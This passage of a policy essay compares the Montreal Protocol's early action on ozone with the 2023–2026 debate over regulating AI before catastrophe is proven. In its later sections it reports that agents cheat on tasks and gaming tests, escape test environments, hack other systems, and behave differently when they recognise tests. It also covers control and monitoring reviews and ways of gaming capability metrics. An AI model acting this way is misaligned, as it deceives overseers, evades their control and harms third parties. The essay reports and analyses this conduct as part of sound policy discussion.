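Benedick and Farman both prized the treaty's provision for regular reviews, although Benedick called the treaty early because it came before the proof of 1988, and Farman called it late because it came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Farman considered this provision the most important article in the treaty and thought the outlook would have been very bleak without it. According to a 2010 article in The Foreign Service Journal, the treaty likewise owed its success to the process it set in motion, not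 to its initial commitments.

Farman also warned about the loopholes negotiators leave. They at first set no end date for HCFCs, the transitional substitutes, and developing countries could keep expanding their use of one of them, HCFC-22, until 2015. Making HCFC-22 also produces HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. Factories could earn income from this loophole because the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, gave them credits for destroying HFC-23. In 2005 these credits made up 64 per cent of the value of all projects in the crediting scheme.

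### When early action is worthwhile

Behind these arguments is a comparison that can be written down. Suppose that a government can either impose controls now or wait for better evidence and impose them only if the harm proves real. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, D the extra loss that waiting would then cause, and K the extra cost of acting now. Early action is worthwhile when

p × D > K

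or, put another way, when p is greater than K/D. Hammitt made a comparison of this kind at Leesburg and in RAND's *Timing Regulations to Prevent Stratospheric-Ozone Depletion*. D is not the whole harm. It leaves out whatever the government could still prevent after waiting, and whatever it could not prevent even by acting now.

In an example with invented numbers, better evidence will arrive in five years, controls until then would cost $10 billion, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the harm is real.

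| Situation | Extra loss from waiting if the harm is real | Expected loss (20% of it) | Extra cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The damage lasts for decades | $100 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | Act |
| Later controls would undo most of the damage | $20 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion | Wait |
| Later controls would undo most of the damage, but rushing them would cost $40 billion more | $60 billion | $12 billion | $10 billion | Act |

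The rows differ only in the cost of waiting. The probability is the same in each, and so is the total harm if nobody ever acted, which could be $1,000 billion. The government should act when the probability is above 10 per cent if the damage lasts for decades, but only when it is above 50 per cent if later controls would undo most of the damage cheaply. CFCs resembled the first case because of their long lifetimes, but they also had something in common with the last, since a rushed phase-out would have forced companies to scrap equipment early.

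If waiting six months does a tenth of the damage of waiting five years and saves a tenth of the cost, the choice between acting and waiting is the same in both cases, though the stakes are smaller for the shorter wait. A longer wait strengthens the case for acting if the damage accelerates, as Benedick feared, or if each year's new refrigerators and factories make later cuts harder.

A review clause also affects the result. The $10 billion figure assumes that the government lifts the controls after five years if the alarm proves false. Suppose that it could not, and that a false alarm would therefore cost $50 billion. In the first situation, the expected cost of acting now would be

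0.2 × $10 billion + 0.8 × $50 billion = $42 billion

This is more than the $20 billion in expected savings from early action, so the government should wait. Being able to reverse a decision can therefore make it worth taking early.

Officials must still choose the numbers to use in the rule. Benedick complained that economists' methods deal badly with costs far in the future. DeCanio reports that the Reagan administration recognised before the signing that its analysis involved ethical questions about how to value risk and treat later generations. An official who gives little weight to people not yet born will calculate a smaller D and may decide to wait, even while accepting every projection.

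Benedick did not think that uncertainty always justified immediate cuts. In 1999 he wanted to relax the Kyoto Protocol's near-term targets. He cited research from Battelle, the American research organisation where he worked, which indicated that the eventual concentration of greenhouse gases depends more on cumulative emissions than on their timing. He argued that governments could therefore let emissions rise for a while, provided that they began at once to develop the technology for much deeper cuts later. In the terms of the rule, he thought that waiting would do little harm and that early cuts would be very expensive.

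Like Benedick's plan, the CFC manufacturers' case for waiting, presented at Leesburg, had depended on deep cuts later, and the doubts that participants raised there apply to his plan too. He would probably have replied that the consequences of ozone loss were clearer than those of climate change, and that a technology strategy was defensible only if it did not encourage delay.

### A good outcome and a good decision

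Benedick told the senators that later events had vindicated the signatories' prudence, because the models had underestimated ozone loss and controls had cost less than expected. Nobody knew either of these things in September 1987. If the reactions missing from the models had protected ozone, the delegates would have looked credulous for acting on the same evidence. He closed both his address and his testimony with Lord Kennet's definition of politics as "the art of taking good decisions on insufficient evidence". Kennet said this in the House of Lords in October 1988, seven months after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported an actual loss of ozone.

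The decision can be defended without relying on what happened afterwards. Projections available before the signing showed substantial losses if emissions kept growing. Moore's figures justified a freeze and a 20 per cent cut even if harm was very unlikely, and an official could reasonably have thought that the projections also met Hammitt's much higher threshold for acting at once. The further 30 per cent cut was less well justified, and governments had given themselves time to reconsider it.

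Benedick's role in the talks is another reason for caution, since it gave him a motive to present the treaty as far-sighted. He repeated the disputed story that satellite computers had rejected the low ozone readings. He also wrote that there was "absolutely no scientific evidence" of ozone depletion caused by CFCs before the signing, which leaves out the suggestive results from McMurdo and makes the decision look bolder. Farman was a participant too, but he had a motive to find the treaty weak because the negotiators had set aside his discovery. Because their biases were opposite, their agreement about the value of regular reviews carries more weight than either man's opinion alone.

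### The missing false alarms

One success cannot show how often early action turns out to be unnecessary. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the best-known collection on precaution, examined a wider range of hazards in 14 case studies. All of them were false negatives, cases in which governments had early warnings and took no preventive action. One of them, described in a chapter by Farman, was CFCs and halons, the case that Benedick presented as a triumph of foresight.

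The editors had also invited industry representatives to submit false positives, cases in which precautionary action had proved unnecessary. No suitable examples emerged, according to a later volume from the European Environment Agency. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 alleged cases. The Nature Institute, an American non-profit organisation, reports in its summary of the later volume that only four were real false positives.

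This is better evidence than a single treaty, but it only measures how often critics' complaints hold up. To measure how often early action is a mistake, researchers would need to start with every case in which governments acted before proof. Some false alarms may also never be detected, because scientists have little reason to keep studying a chemical once it is off the market. Historians also seldom write about warnings that governments rightly ignored.

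A defender of precaution can answer that the policy does not need a high success rate. In the first situation in the table, a government that acted on ten such alarms would spend $100 billion and break even if only one was real. The argument then depends on how much each false alarm costs, and some critics challenge it on this point. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, Lieberman denies that the Montreal Protocol achieved its goals at minimal cost.

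### If the models had erred the other way

Estimates of ozone loss had fallen sharply once before, in the early 1980s. The American ban on CFC spray cans, which cost little, survived, but the EPA's proposal for wider controls and DuPont's research on substitutes did not. A change of government in Washington contributed, but the episode suggests that cheap precautions may be more likely than expensive ones to last once alarm fades.

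Suppose that after the signing, by 1990, scientists had traced the ozone hole to winds and found new reactions that protected ozone elsewhere. Environmental damage could still occur without warning, but the ozone layer would no longer be an example. European producers would have been right to demand proof, even though their motives would have been just as selfish. The United States would have persuaded other countries to pay for controls they did not need, though a year's freeze would have cost little.

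Benedick's advice against exaggeration would look even better. The Americans had made no claims about Antarctica that they would have had to withdraw, so other governments would have had more reason to listen to their next warning. Negotiators would also have needed scientists as much as before, this time to explain why the limits could be relaxed.

It is less certain whether the parties would have relaxed the controls, because the occasion never arose. By 1990 several companies had invested in plants to make substitutes and would have wanted the controls to stay. The voting rules also favoured stricter limits, since a majority had to represent a larger share of consumption to stop the 50 per cent cut than to tighten the controls.

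## The dispute over acting on AI risk before proof, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have argued about whether to control advanced artificial intelligence before anyone has shown that it will cause a catastrophe. In May 2023, the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned an international scientific report on the evidence.

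The dispute is mainly about two dangers. One is that an AI system could act against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they could not stop it. The other is that someone could use a system to kill on a large scale, for instance with a biological weapon. By contrast, fraud and faked images already have identifiable victims, so nobody needs a forecast to justify a law against them.

By December 2026 nobody had recorded a catastrophe of either kind. Researchers had measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks, and developers had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The projection is that more capable systems could do such things on a scale people cannot contain. Experts disagree about how likely that is, how soon it could happen and whether safeguards will keep up.

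### What agents have done

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and using other software. It cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing what the user wanted. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The rates for the two Google models differed almost eightfold, so cheating is evidently not a fixed property of the technology.

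METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, studied agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The agents cheated in 16 per cent of their successes on hard tasks. METR also analysed 44 documented incidents in which an agent had acted against its developer's intentions. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which copies of a model run without their developer's permission, but could not have made one robust. The assessment did not cover subtler ways AI might undermine human control.

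More serious incidents followed that summer. In July, members of the House of Representatives proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models. The proposal followed what Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, described as a hack by a rogue model. Reuters reported in December that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

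These disclosures are strong evidence that containment sometimes fails, because companies have little reason to invent such stories about their own products. They are weaker evidence that a model would try to keep power over people. An agent may break out of a test because that is a quick way to finish its task. Such an agent would have no use for its freedom after finishing, but while it is working it can look much the same from outside as one that is trying to keep power.

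Test results are also an uncertain guide to ordinary use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a low cheating rate in tests may understate the problem. But tests may also overstate it, because testers build scenarios in which cheating is tempting, and an agent doing routine work may seldom meet one.

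### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has let METR check parts of the argument against nonpublic material. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic called the risk from models that automate research and development "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, although the risk could still have been very low.

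In its August report, which covers the period up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence might still support "very low". METR reviewed this section in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

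METR agreed mainly because it thought the model was not capable enough to do great harm. It relied less on training having given the model acceptable aims, or on monitoring catching it in time. METR's reason matters more than its agreement because the reason weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, after the period the report covers. METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but the public version leaves out the examples behind this view. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the assessment on trust, including the part least favourable to the company.

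### How the forecasts are made

If limited capability is the main protection, it matters how long the limits will last. The best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the American research group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027". One of its milestones is the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

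The group's original model started from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes about half the time. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. If it now stands at h and doubles every d months, it will reach a target H after

t = d × log₂(H/h)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the horizon is 16 hours and that an automated coder needs one of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Reaching it would take seven doublings, which is 28 months at four months per doubling and just over four years at seven months. A target ten times higher would add 3.3 doublings. The forecasters also have to judge how far AI will speed up its own development, which would shorten the doubling time.

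Forecasters can measure the past trend but not the target in advance, and a model that finishes long test tasks may still be poor at choosing which experiments are worth running. Their forecasts shift as a result. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The November update concerns more advanced milestones. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Its main new evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding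 up research at one laboratory.

This forecast is more direct than extrapolating from test tasks, but it relies on one laboratory. It also covers only capability, not whether capable systems would be dangerous. A person could accept the 2027 date and still expect the systems to behave well. The agents that already exist could also worry someone who rejects that date.

### The evidence dilemma

The report commissioned at Bletchley gave the policy problem its usual name, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated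 its advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, said at its release in February that the gap between the pace of the technology and effective safeguards remained a critical challenge.

People have used the shortage of evidence about AI risk to argue both for and against acting early. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an article titled *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. That September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. One of his objections was that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

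Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments that wait for strong evidence will tend to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure, whatever their size. Companies choose what to disclose about their own systems, researchers can count some harms more easily than others, and a harm that has never happened leaves no record.

Those who favour acting before proof compare the demand for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, which made the same demand to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it is weaker for AI. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, which the companies disputed. The evidence that would settle the dispute over the worst AI risks does not exist yet, so a sceptic can ask for it in good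 faith.

Casper and his co-authors separate rules about what developers may build from rules about what they must document and disclose. They want governments to begin with documentation and disclosure, and do not conclude that governments should ban things on suspicion. They list 15 goals for these initial rules, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and giving independent assessors access. They reason that a company that says there is too little evidence to justify regulation has no good ground for opposing rules meant to collect more.

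Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) arrive at similar measures from a more cautious starting point in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*. They argue that policy should be informed by evidence and should also help produce it. Governments could encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more about their safety practices, track harm after release and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a related paper, proposes that a large AI conference should work to form a scientific consensus, following the model of the climate panel.

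California has tried something close to this. A year after Newsom's veto, it passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The state still has many choices to make in carrying out the law, and Ziosi and colleagues expect those choices to affect how other governments regulate AI (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

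Rules of this kind cost little and are easy to repeal, but they depend on someone knowing how to gather the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, objected that the main requirements in an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods support the objection. If a law requires a test that nobody can perform well, companies may pass it and regulators may learn little. A reporting requirement is less vulnerable to this problem, because a company hacked by an AI agent can check what the agent's developer reports.

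### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case against relying on estimates of catastrophe. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but no past events are similar enough to an AI catastrophe. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is to rely on forecasters' judgement, but a good record on elections or wars does not demonstrate skill at predicting extinction.

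The forecasters also disagree with one another. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among people with strong records of general forecasting. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to close the gap.

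Nor can a track record easily show who is right about rare events. Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability of 1 per cent to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If the forecaster was right, the chance of that result was

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the true probability was only 0.1 per cent each, it was

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Either forecast could easily be true, but the first would justify ten times as much spending on prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments need reasons the public can examine before they restrict what people do, and that a forecast nobody can check is a poor reason.

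They developed their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves fast. In the meantime they favour resilience, meaning measures that limit damage whatever the cause, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They oppose confining powerful models to a few trusted companies, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

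Their criticism of the probabilities still holds, since after two more years forecasters still have no reference class of catastrophes. It applies to any rule that weighs expected harm against cost, including the one Hammitt used for CFCs. But an official who rejects an estimate of 3 per cent as unreliable has no better reason to assume the risk is zero.

The incidents of 2026 have changed the argument. In 2024, an agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company was mostly a thought experiment. Legislators can now defend containment rules by citing events, without estimating the probability of extinction. Limits on how capable a model may become are harder to defend this way, because the case for them depends on what future systems would do.

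The two camps are close on most of the immediate steps. Narayanan co-wrote the Science article, and he and Kapoor could largely accept Casper's first measures. They disagree over whether a government may hold back a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main AI proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

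The revised FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to evaluate models. An earlier version, which Trahan supported with two Republicans in July, set requirements by developer size, including independent audits and incident reports, and was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

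Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, again with independent evaluators, so no one would have to prove harm to block a release. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff had set out his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), where he pointed to developers losing control of agents and to Congress's failure to regulate social media. He called for independent monitors inside the companies and did not offer a probability of catastrophe.

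The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A separate emergency power would apply when a model posed what Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, described as "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

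The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require developers to obey limits on how fast capabilities grow. This power depends most on forecasts, because it is meant to prevent AI from improving itself faster than people can supervise. Hashim and colleagues think it could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

### What the developers propose

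Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which sets a much higher threshold for blocking a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk.

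California's law uses similar figures to define the dangers that a developer must plan for and report on, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may intervene. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic described its proposals as sensible policies that it had been advocating since June.

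OpenAI's leaders have suggested an agreement among developers. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for continued progress but also for "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. In a short commentary with the same title, the Canadian education researcher Downes (2026) dismisses "evolving limits" as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His complaint has some force, since a limit that evolves can always rise, and Altman and Brockman would leave the limits to an agreement that does not yet exist.

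The measure they suggest is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the pieces of a text, in order, the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Anyone with access to the model can calculate its score on an agreed text, and no one needs evidence of harm to apply the limit. But perplexity does not measure what a model will do with its abilities. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and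 is easy to game. He also thought that a limit based on it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards results and can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text.

| Proposal | What would stop a model |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A government decision that the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval, with no proof of harm needed |
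| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet government standards, or an unacceptable danger; for emergency orders, a serious and immediate one |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm thresholds |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Reaching a capability threshold without demonstrated safeguards |

A finding like METR's in October, that the available evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment, would have different consequences under these proposals. Under Anthropic's draft, it would not be enough to block a model, because the evaluator would not have found an imminent danger. Under Altman and Brockman's principle, the same finding could halt a developer at the next threshold, because the developer would have failed to show that its safeguards were sufficient. A licensing body under the MONITOR Act could also refuse approval for that reason.

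Timing could matter as much as the standard of proof. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to have replaced the best human AI researchers before then. The White House has moved faster on one point, giving developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

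## Where the ozone comparison holds for AI and where it fails

People who want governments to restrict AI cite the Montreal Protocol mostly to show that such restrictions are possible. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, presented it as a blueprint for AI in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. Their guest was Susan Solomon, who led the 1986 expedition to McMurdo. In *From Ozone to AI*, a newsletter about the episode, the Center called inevitability one of the most dangerous myths about the future.

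Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, use the ozone comparison more cautiously. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, listed the Montreal Protocol beside nuclear and chemical arms agreements. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has drafted its own treaty. He wanted his audience to conclude that governments have done similar things before, but not that doing so for AI would be easy, and he named several ways in which AI differs.

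Some of these accounts get the history wrong. In 1987, 24 nations signed the treaty on the day and agreed to halve their use of CFCs, when nobody had yet established what was causing the ozone hole. But on the episode's web page, *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), the Center wrote that all 198 UN member nations signed an agreement that year to phase out the chemicals causing the hole. On the podcast, Solomon understated the original treaty by describing it as a freeze with a hope of later cuts, although it already contained cuts of 20 and 50 per cent.

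Governments signed the Montreal Protocol's moderate controls in 1987 on incomplete evidence, before the aircraft findings and the Ozone Trends Panel. They agreed to a strict phase-out in London in 1990, when the evidence was good. A more serious mistake is to say that they acted once the science was settled, which would make the case an argument for waiting until researchers resolve the dispute over AI. Jehn comes close to this when he writes that resistance faltered as evidence accumulated, which fairly describes the 1990 agreement but not the 1987 one.

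### Mechanism and models

By 1987 chemists had been testing Molina and Rowland's theory for 13 years and had confirmed its main steps by measurement. They still disputed how much ozone would disappear, and where.

How someone might misuse AI is also fairly clear. A model could give a person who wants to make a biological weapon help that he could not have found elsewhere, and testers can try to measure how much it helps. Loss of control involves more steps. Training could reward behaviour that the developers did not intend, a more capable agent could carry that behaviour further, and the developers could notice too late or be unable to stop it. There is some evidence for the first step. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in training environments, the simulated tasks that reward agents for good results, contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese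 news report. But nobody can calculate from measurements of today's models how a much more capable one will behave. The later steps still rest on argument, without anything like the laboratory chemistry that supported the ozone theory.

Independent ozone models also agreed fairly well when UNEP gave them the same inputs at Würzburg. The nearest AI equivalent is the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which AI experts and general forecasters heard the same arguments for months, yet their final estimates of the probability of extinction still differed by a factor of about eight. Both groups gave judgements rather than running models, so nobody could trace the gap to a particular assumption.

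In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) modelled how several ways of slowing AI would change the path of its capabilities. Their model comes from one group, the AI Futures Project, much as the EPA's analysis was one agency's model when it reached the Vienna Group in February 1987. Several groups could repeat the exercise with the same assumptions about computing power, better training methods and the share of research that AI does. If their results agreed, the remaining dispute would be about the inputs, some of which are measurable. All the results could still be wrong, as the Würzburg experts warned about their own.

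The inputs may be harder to obtain for AI than they were for ozone in 1987, when anyone could read the reaction rates in a journal. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

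### A common measure

Negotiators in 1987 had one unit for many chemicals. They could multiply the mass m of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP) and add up the results:

total = m₁ × ODP₁ + m₂ × ODP₂ + … + mₙ × ODPₙ

By this measure, 100 kilograms of CFC-113 counted as 80 kilograms of CFC-11. The scores came from models and some were provisional, but they represented each chemical's contribution to the harm itself, ozone depletion. Governments could take the masses from production records.

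The closest proposal for AI comes from Pachocki (2026), who proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts data, and on other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, so progress in that process should show how fast AI as a whole is advancing.

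Developers usually report the same information as a loss, L, the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct pieces of text:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^L

These figures describe a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But he objected that a limit on loss ignores everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. His evidence was a comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

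| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Used here as the reference | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same on pretraining in OpenAI's own graph, although they were nearly three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go more than slightly below GPT-4's perplexity, most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 would still have been allowed. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would now have more effect.

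Ozone negotiators could deal with manufacturers switching to CFC-113 because they had a score for its effect on ozone. Nobody has a similar way to convert between better pretraining and more reinforcement learning. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no good scale for AI capability exists, because no unit represents the same amount of improvement at every level, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. If Lewis is right, regulators could use scores to rank models, but not to determine whether one was twice as capable as another.

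Kaplan's next objection was that a developer could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. A single Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite, so the model appears hopeless. Auditors would catch this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Ozone controls did not have this problem, because a producer could conceal a kilogram of CFC-12 but could not change how much ozone it destroyed.

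Kaplan also warned that developers under such a limit would focus more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights Kaplan's concern that developers could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. Someone could steal it, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly.

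The two companies' losses can't currently be compared because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Kaplan points out (reported by Faisal, 2026, in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Pachocki had listed the same difficulty. It may be the easiest to fix, since Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could readily build a shared test.

Other proposals are based on the computing power used in training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this appealed to regulators because they can track chips and energy, and because for several years more computing power predicted more capability. But a limit at 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, because they were trained with fewer operations, in many cases far fewer.

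Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but readers need not trust him to accept his argument, because Larsen and colleagues favour a perplexity limit and still find most of the same faults in it. They think the limit would set a standard that developers could amend. Kaplan would also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to the feared harm than perplexity is, but harder to measure. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking AI-led research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power.

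### Producers, substitutes and benefits

Solomon estimated that perhaps a dozen companies worldwide produced CFCs. A similarly small number of companies develop the most capable AI models, and even fewer supply the chips. Nvidia designs many of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Scher estimated, with some hesitation, that about three factories produce all the advanced processors.

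Access to trade was one of the ozone treaty's main incentives for joining. As Jehn explains, the parties restricted trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contained them or were made with them. A country outside an AI agreement might likewise lose access to chips. But a country that stayed out of the ozone treaty only added its own emissions to the total, whereas one developer outside an AI agreement might cause a catastrophe alone. MIRI's proposed treaty therefore goes far beyond trade measures. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would acknowledge a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed.

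AI has no close equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs. DuPont had identified HFC-134a a decade before the signing, and a refrigerator that used it would still keep food cold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full text of MIRI's proposal, would let people keep today's safe applications but require them to give up whatever more capable models could have done for them. A substitute would be a way to build those models safely. A limit might push companies to look for one, as American officials hoped controls would do for CFCs, but in 1987 chemists already knew which compounds were promising. Nobody knows whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on systems more capable than their makers.

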